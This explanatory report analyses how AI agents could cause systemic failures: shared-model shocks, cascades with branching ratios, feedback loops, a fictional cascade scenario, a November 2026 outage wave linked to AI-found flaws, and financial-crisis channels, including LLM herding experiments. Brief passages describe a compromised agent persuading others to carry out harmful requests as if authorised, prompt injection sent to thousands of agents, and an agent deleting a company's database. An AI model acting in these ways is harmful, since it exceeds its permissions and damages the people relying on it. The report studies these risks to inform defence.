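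Averages can hide this danger. If 1,000 firms each run an agent with a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, about ten agents fail in a typical month. More than 25 would fail in the same month less than once in 4,000 years.

Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a shared update. Each month there is a 0.5% chance that the update disables all 1,000 agents, and each firm also has a 0.5% chance of failing by itself. The long-run average is still about ten failures a month. But in most months only about five firms fail, and about once every 17 years all 1,000 fail together.

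No firm could detect the difference from its own records, since its own risk is 1% either way. Even a regulator with everyone's records could easily miss it, because there is a 55% chance of no shared failure in ten years. Until one happened, the second group of firms would look safer than the first. Failures also do more harm when they coincide. If ten firms are down, their customers can go to the other 990 and repair teams can handle the work, but neither is possible if all 1,000 are down.

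Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. In their model, an agent's harm is the sum of its own accidents and a shock shared by the whole fleet. They measure tail risk by the average harm in the worst few percent of cases. In one example, each agent's own accidents cause 0.15 units of harm on average, and a shared shock with a 3% probability adds one unit per agent, so the overall average is 0.18 units per agent. In a very large fleet, harm from the agents' own accidents is nearly always close to 0.15 units per agent, but the shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases. Average harm in those cases is therefore 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75 units per agent, and adding more agents does not reduce it.

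In their customer-service simulation, a firm with one agent would need $2,245 to cover its losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. With 256 independent agents, it would need $153 per agent, because the agents usually wouldn't have large losses at the same time. If all 256 agents used the same model, it would need $782 per agent, about five times as much as with independent agents.

The theorem shows what follows if a shared shock exists, not how likely or severe one would be. Two firms that use the same model give it different instructions, tools and permissions. Princeton University's reliability tests found that even with identical instructions, agents built on one model often succeed on one run and fail on the next. That randomness makes a subtle error of judgement less likely to affect every firm in the same hour. The risk of simultaneous failure is clearer when a provider's service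 goes down, or when an attacker sends the same working prompt injection to thousands of agents.

### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one linked system to the next. On August 14, 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. Their load moved to other lines, which also overloaded. Meanwhile, a software fault kept the local utility's alarms from warning its operators. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

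AI agents may share passwords or tools, so an attacker who controls one can reach another. One agent's output also often becomes another's input, which lets errors build up and makes it hard to find where they began, as Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) point out in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of research on how people work with AI. For example, a purchasing agent might misread a price, and a budgeting agent might then cut spending to match it.

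Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many further agents each failed agent affects on average. Nagaraj and Lee call this number the branching ratio and calculate it by multiplying an agent's average number of links by the chance that an error crosses each link. If the ratio is below 1, each round of failures is smaller than the last and the cascade stops. If it is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of new agents to affect. The same threshold applies to epidemics, where the ratio is the number of people each patient infects.

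Suppose each agent has links to four others on average, and an error has a 20% chance of crossing each link. Each failure then directly causes an average of 4 × 0.2, or 0.8, more failures, a figure called the branching ratio. The first failure leads to 0.8 more on average, then 0.64, then 0.51, and so on. The average total, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five agents. In about 45% of cases, the error never leaves the agent where it started.

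At 30% per link, the branching ratio β is 1.2. Most cascades still die out early, but about 31% grow large, and those reach about 31% of the network, or around 3,100 agents in a network of 10,000. The two percentages are equal because this model uses the same equation for both. For the share S of the network that a large cascade reaches, the equation is S = 1 − e^(−βS).

| Chance of crossing each link | Branching ratio | Result in a very large network |
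|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Cascades average 1.7 agents |
| 20% | 0.8 | Cascades average 5 agents |
| 25% | 1.0 | The threshold |
| 30% | 1.2 | A large cascade reaches 31% of agents |
| 40% | 1.6 | A large cascade reaches 64% of agents |
| 50% | 2.0 | A large cascade reaches 80% of agents |

A network can also cross the threshold without any agent becoming less reliable. If the chance of an error spreading across each link stays at 20% but the average number of links rises from four to six, the ratio rises from 0.8 to 1.2. A firm that connects its agents to two more suppliers might see no change in its own error rate, and years of small, contained failures would be weak evidence that the larger network is safe.

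Agents can also spread failures by persuasion. A compromised agent can send another a message that makes a harmful request look authorised, and the recipient may carry it out with its own legitimate permissions. This works like prompt injection from a web page, except that the text comes from a colleague's agent. Nagaraj and Lee add a separate branching ratio for such messages. If it is 0.4, and the ratio for shared passwords and tools is 0.8, the total is 1.2. A security team that tested only the passwords and tools would wrongly conclude that the network was below the threshold of 1.

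Adding the two ratios is valid only if an agent persuaded into a harmful action can then spread the problem through both kinds of link. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this may not hold. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, the larger of the two ratios determines whether a cascade grows, and a cascade in this network would stay contained.

### Agents that react to each other

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs for the same textbook about flies. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's, and the other set its price just below the first one's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy was listed at more than $23 million. Each rule made some sense alone, and neither would have produced that price without the other.

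This kind of runaway feedback happens when a full round of reactions makes the original change larger. If the two programs had together lowered the price by 5% a round, it would have drifted down instead. Delays can also cause trouble, because an agent may keep responding to a problem that others have already dealt with.

Nagaraj and Lee represent feedback with a number λ, between 0 and 1, which is the share of its peers' average behaviour that each agent adds to its own. Feedback multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1 ÷ (1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. If λ is constant, the effect is fairly predictable, because feedback enlarges a shared shock but does not create one.

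However, if agents copy each other more when conditions are bad, they can all go wrong together even if each runs on a different model, because they still follow each other. In one illustration, λ rises from 0.1 in calm conditions to 0.6 under stress, and average harm more than doubles, from 0.167 to 0.375 units. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise under stress a conjecture. No experiment has tested it, and in a market experiment they cite, off-the-shelf language models copied each other less than finance professionals did.

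### Actions too fast or too final to correct

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital started using new software, but one of its eight servers was still running old code. The firm made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Staff noticed the problem but could not find its cause, and they made it worse by removing the correct code from the other seven servers.

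Speed matters because the damage keeps growing until people notice a fault, understand it and stop it. An agent that sends one wrong payment an hour will have sent very few by the time an accountant looks, but one that sends ten a second will have sent 6,000 in ten minutes. A slower agent can do just as much damage over a weekend when nobody is watching.

A separate problem is that some actions, such as leaking private data or sending certain digital payments, cannot be reversed, however quickly somebody notices. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only way to reduce the risk from such actions is to prevent them.

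A fast or irreversible action becomes a systemic danger when the agent controls something that many organisations rely on, or when the same action happens in many places before anyone can intervene. Otherwise, the harm can stay local, as with the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds but affected only one company's customers. Speed also makes a cascade harder to contain, because staff may have only a few minutes to cut the link between one firm's agents and another's.

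### What the mathematics leaves out

Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the theory, and describe them as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". None comes from a real deployment. The 31% in the cascade example is correct for those assumed numbers, but it is not evidence about the networks that businesses have now.

The cascade model assumes that links are random and that errors cross each one independently and with the same probability. Real networks have hubs, such as cloud providers and payment companies, that connect to very many others. Hubs generally make it easier for a cascade to spread, so the average number of links can understate the risk. The model also gives only the final size of a cascade, not how long it takes, which largely determines whether people can stop it.

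The biggest unknown is the probability of a shared shock. A fleet may have had at most one, and attackers keep changing their methods, so past records are a poor guide. Nagaraj and Lee regard this problem as largely unsolved and recommend testing a range of assumptions instead of relying on one estimate.

One set of equations may also not suit every industry. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, observes that pandemics and computer viruses spread similarly, but that a financial collapse has a structure probably not found in any other field. The threshold at 1 helps explain why small changes can have large effects, but an analyst would still need to know how a particular power grid or payment system works before using the threshold to predict anything.

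### Failures that no single firm can stop

The equations treat agents as parts of one fleet, but in practice agents belong to firms with different interests. The non-profit Cooperative AI Foundation published a survey of the resulting dangers, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. The survey identifies three ways groups of agents can fail, depending on their incentives. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when two delivery agents each wait for the other to move. In conflict, their goals are opposed. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

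The survey also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including network effects (errors spreading along links between agents) and destabilising dynamics (runaway feedback). Most earlier surveys of AI risk looked at individual systems. This one adds that a group of agents can cause harm even if each does what its owner wants, so testing agents separately will miss some of the risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), which announced the survey, presents it as a starting point for research and policy.

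Who can stop a failure depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, distinguish three settings:

| Setting | Example | Who can stop a failing agent |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's agents process a claim | The insurer |
| Several organisations share a set of rules | Buyers' and sellers' agents meet in an online marketplace | Each firm for its own agents, and the marketplace through its rules |
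| Nobody governs the whole | Agents deal with strangers' agents on the open internet | Each owner for its own agents, with no authority over the rest |

The insurer can switch off its whole system if a claim goes wrong. A firm in the marketplace can switch off only its own agent, and may hesitate if that means losing sales while competitors keep trading. On the open internet, a firm may not know whose agent it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues expect an individual firm to have less control at each step. Their categories describe who can act, not how often failures happen in each setting.

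Firms will pay to keep their own data safe, but a firm that prevents a cascade bears the whole cost while others get most of the benefit. This helps explain why most advice to businesses is about protecting themselves.

### The "Great Agentic Cascade" of July 2028

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website Schneier on Security, opens with a fictional cascade that kills hundreds of people and wipes trillions of dollars off stock markets. The website belongs to the security specialist Bruce Schneier, but the essay appears to be by someone else because it discusses his book in the third person. Its author invites readers to quibble with the story's details, which are worth checking because the story combines all four mechanisms.

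| Step in the story | What it would require | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A bug at a major internet provider disrupts many services | Heavy reliance on one provider | High: similar outages happened in October and November 2025 |
| Agents at the affected companies rent servers from other cloud firms | Usable copies of software and data elsewhere, and permission to spend money | Moderate: only well-prepared companies could do it |
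| The other cloud firms' agents mistake the rush for an attack and restrict customers | No correction by staff, even with the first outage in the news | Moderate |
| Companies turn on their own servers, and power utilities' agents start rolling blackouts | Extra demand that exceeds the grid's reserves, and agents with authority to cut off customers | Low |
| Millions of self-driving vehicles pull over and block ambulances | Millions of vehicles that cannot drive without a connection | Low at that scale, though robotaxis have frozen in traffic |
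| Small investors' agents chase price swings until all markets close | Agents that still have power and a connection | Moderate for brief turmoil, low for a long crisis |

The electricity step is the weakest. Companies that turn on spare servers are mostly replacing work that has stopped elsewhere, so total demand would rise less than in the story. Grid operators also keep reserves to cover the sudden loss of a large power station. Large groups of data centres can still disturb a grid. In July 2024, about 60 of them in Virginia switched to their own generators at almost the same time, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and the operators rebalanced the grid without a blackout.

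The market step also conflicts with the earlier ones. If the internet and the power are failing, many small investors' agents will be offline too. US exchanges pause all trading when share prices fall 7% in a day. Even in the story, a temporary market shutdown helps restore order, so an automatic or official cut-off eventually works.

A chain of events is less likely than any of its parts. If each of the five steps after the bug had a 50% chance of following from the one before, only about 3% of such bugs would lead to the full disaster. At 80% per step, about a third would. The true figure could be higher than such a calculation suggests, because the steps are not independent. Staff already dealing with one emergency are less likely to catch the next. There are also many other routes to a cascade, so the overall risk could be high even if this route is unlikely. The essay likewise says that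 its concern is the variety of ways in which agents could interact.

None of the agents in the story malfunctions, which is its most realistic feature. The cloud firms restrict traffic to protect their servers, the utilities cut power to protect the grid, and the vehicles pull over to protect their passengers. Each action is a sensible local safety measure, but it shifts the problem to someone else. The same thing happened in the 2003 blackout, when protective equipment disconnected overloaded lines and shifted their load to lines that were still working.

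### Why cascades usually stop

Most failures never spread far, and the branching ratio, which is the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, helps to explain why. When the ratio is below 1, a chain of failures tends to die out. Reducing the number of links between agents, or the chance that an error crosses them, can keep it below 1.

Slack is spare capacity or time that lets an organisation absorb a failure without passing it on. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, rental firms could piece together their bookings from other records. Slack costs money, and firms often adopt agents to cut that cost. A rental firm that no longer has staff who can take a booking by hand is less able to absorb a failure, even if its agent is more accurate than the staff were.

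Imperfect human checks can still have a large effect. In the earlier example with four links and a 30% chance per link, suppose that people review each message between agents and catch half of the errors. The chance falls to 15%, the branching ratio drops from 1.2 to 0.6, and the average cascade involves only 2.5 agents. But if busy reviewers catch just one error in ten, the ratio is 1.08, and a large cascade could still reach about 14% of the network. Ahmed and colleagues describe how people who supervise several agents face more plausible-looking output than they can examine, and some begin to approve it without really checking. A cascade makes this worse because the reviewers' workload peaks when they have the least time.

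Variety between systems also hinders a cascade. An attack written for one program often fails on another, just as the CrowdStrike update did not affect computers with different security software. It is less clear whether variety protects against persuasion. A message that presents a fraudulent invoice as urgent targets the agent's task rather than its software, so it may work on agents from several developers. Variety also adds work, since a firm that uses three models has to test and secure all three.

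Automatic cut-offs can act faster than people. A spending limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop, and a limit on deletions would give staff time to ask questions. Cut-offs work best when the shutdown affects only the faulty system. If other organisations depend on that system, shutting it down may spread the failure, as in the 2003 blackout.

Firms can also divide their agents into groups that have no links to each other. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a network with a branching ratio of 2 could lose 80% of its agents to one cascade. Eight separate groups would limit the loss to 10% if the failure starts in only one group, but an attacker could start failures in all eight. Separation would also prevent the groups from messaging each other, which defeats the purpose of having many agents.

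### What researchers have measured

Researchers have modelled these failures much more than they have measured them. No study among those discussed here reports the branching ratio of a real network of business agents, or the share of failures that agents on the same model have in common. Ahmed and colleagues review earlier research and add no new measurements. Darius and colleagues built scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system, and wrote in December 2025 that research on systemic risks from interacting AI was only beginning. Reid and colleagues list gaps in the evidence as an open problem.

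The better measurements are of single agents. Princeton University's tests measure how often one agent fails at a task, but not whether a second agent would notice the mistake or act on it. Cyera's collection of incidents sorts damage by type but does not show how often an error passed from one firm's agent to another's. A lack of recorded cascades would be only weak evidence of safety, because a company that receives bad data from a supplier may never learn that an agent produced it.

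Some of the missing numbers would not be hard to collect. A firm could insert harmless errors into messages between its agents and measure the share that recipients accept and pass on. Multiplying that share by the average number of recipients per message would give a rough branching ratio for the firm's network. Developers could run the same tests on groups of models from different companies and publish the results, as Schneier on Security suggests. The links between firms would be harder to map, since companies rarely disclose which agents have access to which systems.

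Even with good records of failures, investigators would still have to work out what caused them. If 50 companies go offline on the same day, they may share a faulty supplier, one may have passed the failure to the others, or their automated systems may have reacted to each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that these causes can look the same in overall figures. To tell them apart, investigators need to know what failed first and how the systems were connected.

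## Did AI cause the wave of US outages in November 2026?

Over six days in November 2026, technical failures disrupted email for Microsoft customers in more than 70 countries, stopped flights across the United States, and hit several large banks, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Some officials said AI was partly responsible because AI tools had found so many security flaws that organisations were rushing to install patches (software changes that fix such flaws), and some patches had gone wrong. They did not say that an AI agent had broken anything. Some evidence supports their explanation for the failures at the banks and the NSA, but the two largest failures, at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), appear to have had other causes.

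### Timeline

Microsoft's outage began at 16:20 UTC on November 12 and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. That number probably overstates the effect, because some customers had only partial or intermittent trouble.

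The FAA's network became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, and air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

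Deutscher reported that some applications used by United's pilots were offline for 30 minutes, while *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) reported that departing flights were delayed by about 90 minutes. Both could be right, since flights can stay late after the software recovers. For the banks and Apple, the best public measure of the outages' scale is the number of complaints to Downdetector, a website where people report services that have stopped working. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) published Downdetector's figures.

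| Date | Organisation | Scale and duration | Cause given by the organisation | What others said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 12–13 | Microsoft | Email and other services in over 70 countries, for almost 24 hours | A hidden defect, exposed by heavy load | Some commentators suspected pressure to patch |
| November 13 | FAA | Flights halted nationwide for over four hours | A badly installed router | The contractor blamed incompatible routers |
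| November 16 | Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist | Customers had trouble reaching accounts; about 90,000 US complaints about Chase | A software bug, in Chase's case | A senator's office blamed badly applied patches |
| About November 16 | United Airlines | Pilots' applications offline for 30 minutes; fewer than 150 flights affected | A technical issue | Some commentators included it in the same wave |
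| November 17 | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store; about 81,000 US complaints | A faulty internal update | Some commentators included it in the same wave |
| November 17 | NSA | A classified internal network; duration undisclosed | A technical problem, with no public details | The same senator's office blamed a badly applied patch |

None of the organisations called its failure an attack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on November 17 that officials had looked closely at the week's outages and ruled out cyberattacks.

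### What failed at Microsoft

According to Deutscher, Microsoft at first described two software bugs, one three months old and the other from the day before the outage. In its final report on November 20, Microsoft (2026) named a single defect in the way Windows was set up for its email service. Three conditions together exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the email system's servers, and North American use was at its peak.

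The defect came with a July update to the gateway servers, which handle incoming connections. Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less harm. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. When one server froze, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

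This spread quickly because the remaining servers had to take on the load of those that failed. If total traffic stays the same, losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each of the others by about 16% (1 ÷ 0.86), and losing 80% multiplies it by five. Restarted servers faced a backlog of waiting connections and froze again. Microsoft's usual methods for withdrawing a bad update did not work quickly on one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

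This history fits poorly with the theory of rushed patches. The update had been running for more than three months, and Microsoft said the weakness in its testing was the choice of hardware. More testing time would have helped only if the testers had used different machines.

### What failed in air traffic control

The organisations involved disagree about who was at fault for the ground stop. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the FAA's network, said on November 30 that two types of router were incompatible, and that moving a circuit from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse. The next day the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026).

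Bedford gave the fullest account of the events, reported in Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install the router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. On November 13 a technician forced the installation through, unaware that the main fibre line was faulty. The router then sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line, which spread through the network. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on December 2 that the contractor had misconfigured the router and that its staff at the site were poorly equipped to monitor the network. The router's maker, Juniper, had already said that the device worked as the installer had configured it.

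ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Whoever proves to be at fault, these accounts all concern equipment for a planned move from copper to fibre, and none involves a security patch or an AI tool. The FAA had a similar failure in 2009, long before the current AI models existed. That outage delayed 820 flights, and the department's inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had misconfigured.

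### The evidence about the banks and the NSA

The case for AI's involvement is stronger here, though the evidence is mostly second-hand. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked both the NSA outage and the "banking outages" to botched patches in a statement to Forlini (2026) for *'A failure of implementation'*. The Washington Sun, a news outlet, had reported that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress the same thing. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Sun relied on three unnamed people familiar with those talks.

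Warner's office and the Sun's sources could be repeating the same briefings, so they may not be two independent confirmations. The briefings would still be good evidence, since a bank or agency knows what it changed before its systems failed. But a bank also has some reason to prefer this explanation, because breaking a service while defending customers from hackers is less embarrassing than breaking it through an ordinary mistake.

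Clayton also said that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before, but this general statement doesn't show what caused any one outage. Other administration officials said the outages were not connected. If they meant that no failure spread from one organisation to another, the patching theory could still be right, because each organisation could have broken its own systems under the same pressure.

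Some coverage went well beyond this evidence. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) included the grounded flights and the Microsoft outage among the failures it discussed, although the detailed reports on both now point to other causes. A record of system changes could settle whether AI caused the banks' outages. If engineers had patched a system shortly before it failed, and service returned once they removed the patch, the link between the patch and the outage would be fairly clear. It would also matter whether an AI tool had found the flaw being patched, since firms were installing patches long before such tools existed.

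### How finding flaws could lead to outages

The proposed mechanism starts with AI models that search software for security flaws much faster than people can. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier. The November update fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

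Attackers have similar tools, so a firm that knows about a flaw has to assume someone else may find it. Publishing a patch adds to the danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then target anyone who has not installed it. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, quoted the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth, who put the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days. A negative figure means attacks typically begin before a patch is available.

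Firms therefore try to install patches sooner, which leaves less time to test each one. A patch can fix one program and break another that relied on the old behaviour. At a bank, for example, a patch might make a login server reject an outdated type of connection. If an old payments program still uses that type, customers can log in but can't pay anyone. Testing only the login server would not reveal the problem.

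Releasing more patches makes an outage more likely, even if the quality of each patch stays the same. If each patch had a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, independently of the others, the chance of at least one outage would be about 16% with 170 patches and 75% with 1,400. If hurried testing doubled the risk of each patch, the chance with 1,400 would rise to 94%. The 0.1% is invented, and the real increase would be smaller because no firm uses every product that Microsoft patches.

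In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic model. The contractors may have known less than the staff about how the bank's older systems fit together, but the staffing figures do not show that a patch caused the bank's outage.

Rushing a patch can be a reasonable choice for a firm. Suppose another week of testing would cut a bank's chance of an outage by one percentage point but raise its chance of a break-in by the same amount. If an outage costs the bank $10 million and a break-in costs it $50 million, the extra testing reduces expected losses from outages by $100,000 but raises those from break-ins by $500,000, so the bank should patch now. If the outage would also cost customers and other firms $60 million, the expected saving from testing rises to $700,000, and waiting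 would be better overall unless a break-in would cost outsiders more than $20 million. The bank has little reason to count either cost to outsiders.

People in the industry disagree about whether the problem will last. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, called it a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that it is more like closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He hopes the number of flaws will peak and then fall as firms fix the underlying problems. That will happen only if they remove old flaws faster than new software introduces others.

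### Coincidence

Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, Ookla, thinks the timing was mostly chance. He told Gioino that nothing really linked the outages, and that outages in the company's US and UK data have become rarer since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years. Downdetector defines a large outage as one that draws more than 50,000 US reports about a company in a day, and records slightly more than one a week. The week in November had four, and only two weeks in the past year had more.

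A simple calculation supports Giles. If large outages happen at random at an average rate of 1.1 a week, a week with four or more should occur about once every nine months. The cluster is unusual but needs no special explanation. US complaints also reached 6.4 million that week, four times the normal number, but this is less remarkable than it seems because Microsoft's outage accounted for nearly 3.9 million of them.

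The patching theory also doesn't fit October well. Microsoft released a record number of fixes that month, but Downdetector reported few outages. Some firms may have installed the fixes weeks later, but the theory assumes they were rushing to install them.

Still, Downdetector's data cannot rule out a role for patches. The website counts complaints and has no information about what went wrong inside a company. It also misses failures the public cannot see, such as the one on the NSA's classified network. The decline since 2022 is weak evidence about the much more recent surge in patching, because one extra large outage caused by rushed patches in the autumn of 2026 would barely have changed the long-term trend.

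### The CrowdStrike comparison

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 19, 2024, is a much clearer case of a security measure causing a systemic failure. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise a new attack technique. It referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the mismatch.

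CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. As at Microsoft in 2026, finding the fault did not immediately restore service.

The 2024 outage was a common-cause failure, in which one bad file reached thousands of organisations within minutes. In November 2026 the organisations failed on different days, and the known faults were different. If the patching theory is right about the banks and the NSA, they shared a patching workload. Failures caused by a shared workload are less likely to hit everyone in the same hour, but they are harder to end because no supplier can stop them by withdrawing a single file. Releasing changes in stages would have limited the damage in 2024, but it would help less when a firm has hundreds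 of urgent patches waiting, because each stage gives attackers more time.

### An indirect route to systemic failure

The November outages do not show an everyday harm growing into a systemic failure, because no AI agent is known to have deleted data, exceeded its permissions or passed an error to another agent. The disruption was also far from catastrophic, since Microsoft's email returned within a day and flights resumed the same evening.

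If the account from Warner's office is correct, however, AI can strain shared systems even when it does what its users want. The models found real flaws, and people then made more changes than their organisations could safely test. Restricting an agent's access would have saved PocketOS's database, but it would not prevent outages like these. People who compile AI incidents could easily miss them, because the immediate cause would be a patch that a person had approved.

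The ground stop suggests that a small problem can trigger such a failure. One router at a site in Arkansas was enough to halt departures nationwide, and AI apparently played no part. In a network that fragile, every additional hurried change adds to the risk of an outage, whether the hurry comes from AI or from an ordinary deadline.

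## Could AI agents cause a financial crisis?

AI agents could help start a financial crisis or make one worse, though none is known to have done so. Trading agents could all sell at once, agents that manage people's savings could all withdraw at once, and an attack or breakdown could disable a supplier that many banks share. Researchers have simulated mass selling and mass withdrawals, with mixed results. Central bankers worry more about cyberattacks, partly because few trading firms let agents make risky decisions on their own.

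### How a financial failure becomes systemic

A financial firm can fail without harming many others. Knight Capital's losses in 2012, for example, did not stop markets from working. Failures become systemic mainly through runs, forced sales and halted payments.

In a run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Banks are vulnerable because they put most deposits into loans and bonds that they cannot quickly sell at full price. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) illustrate this with Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies that collapsed in March 2023. It owed depositors about $173 billion, and held $13 billion in cash and similar assets and $174 billion in longer-term ones. That was enough to repay everyone if they waited. If everyone withdrew at once and the bank had to sell its longer-term assets at a 15%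 discount, it would have about $161 billion, or 93 cents for each dollar of deposits. The first people to leave would get all their money and the last would get nothing, so it makes sense to run if others are running. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) recount in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* that customers asked for more than $40 billion in a single day.

Forced sales happen when investors have borrowed to buy assets. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans, and its lenders require its stake to be at least 10% of the bonds' value. If the bonds lose 5%, the fund's stake falls to $5 million, so it can hold only $50 million of bonds and must sell $45 million of them. Those sales push the price down further, which forces other funds with similar loans to sell too.

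A technical fault can also stop payments. In November 1985, a software error at the Bank of New York kept it from delivering government bonds to buyers and collecting their money, but it still had to pay for the bonds it received. The bank borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Without the loan, firms that were counting on its payments might have missed their own.

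Central banks can stop many runs by lending in this way, and deposit insurance gives most small savers little reason to join one. Both work better against a shortage of cash than against real losses.

### The flash crash of May 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, is the best-known case of automated traders reacting to each other. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The manager's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few investors wanted to keep the contracts.

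The fall spread from futures to shares, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) puts the temporary loss in market value at nearly $1 trillion. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price began to recover, and most shares followed by about 3 p.m. The Dow Jones index, which had been down about 9%, closed about 3% lower. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

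Experts still disagree about how much the large sale was to blame. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, including some that day, was later convicted in the US. Both explanations also depend on the nervous market and the links between exchanges that Chilton described.

The crash ended before losses could force many other investors to sell, so it did not become a crisis. Lenders had little time to demand more collateral. Nothing had happened to the companies, so investors had good reason to buy the shares again. Banks did not lose enough to frighten their depositors, and payments continued normally. If prices had stayed down 9% for several days, some investors who had borrowed to buy shares would have had to sell, and losses could have reached their lenders.

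A similar fall might last longer in another market. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in June 2026 that AI could bring fast, automated trading to assets that are harder to sell. In many of those markets, buyers and sellers trade directly instead of through an exchange. Adrian noted that tools for halting trading may work less well there (*Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, 2026).

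### Do AI traders copy each other?

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy other investors, which can push prices far from what an asset is worth. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tests whether language models herd. It repeats an earlier experiment in which 32 finance professionals each received a private hint about whether an asset had a high or low value, saw what others had traded, and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee gave four language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, much the same instructions.

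The models followed their private hints in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hints because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they tended to trade against the trend instead of joining it.

This is good news for financial stability, but Hansen and Lee also found that the models relied too heavily on their own hints. Other people's trades contain information, so following them is sometimes the most profitable choice. When the researchers explained this and told the models to maximise profit, the models herded when that was profitable, though they still tended to favour their own hints. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance.

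Changing the colours of the hints also made a large difference. The models did well when green meant that the asset was probably valuable and red meant that it probably was not, but they gave very few rational answers when the researchers swapped the colours. A person might make the same mistake, but if many trading agents shared this weakness, they could all make the same bad trade because of a colour.

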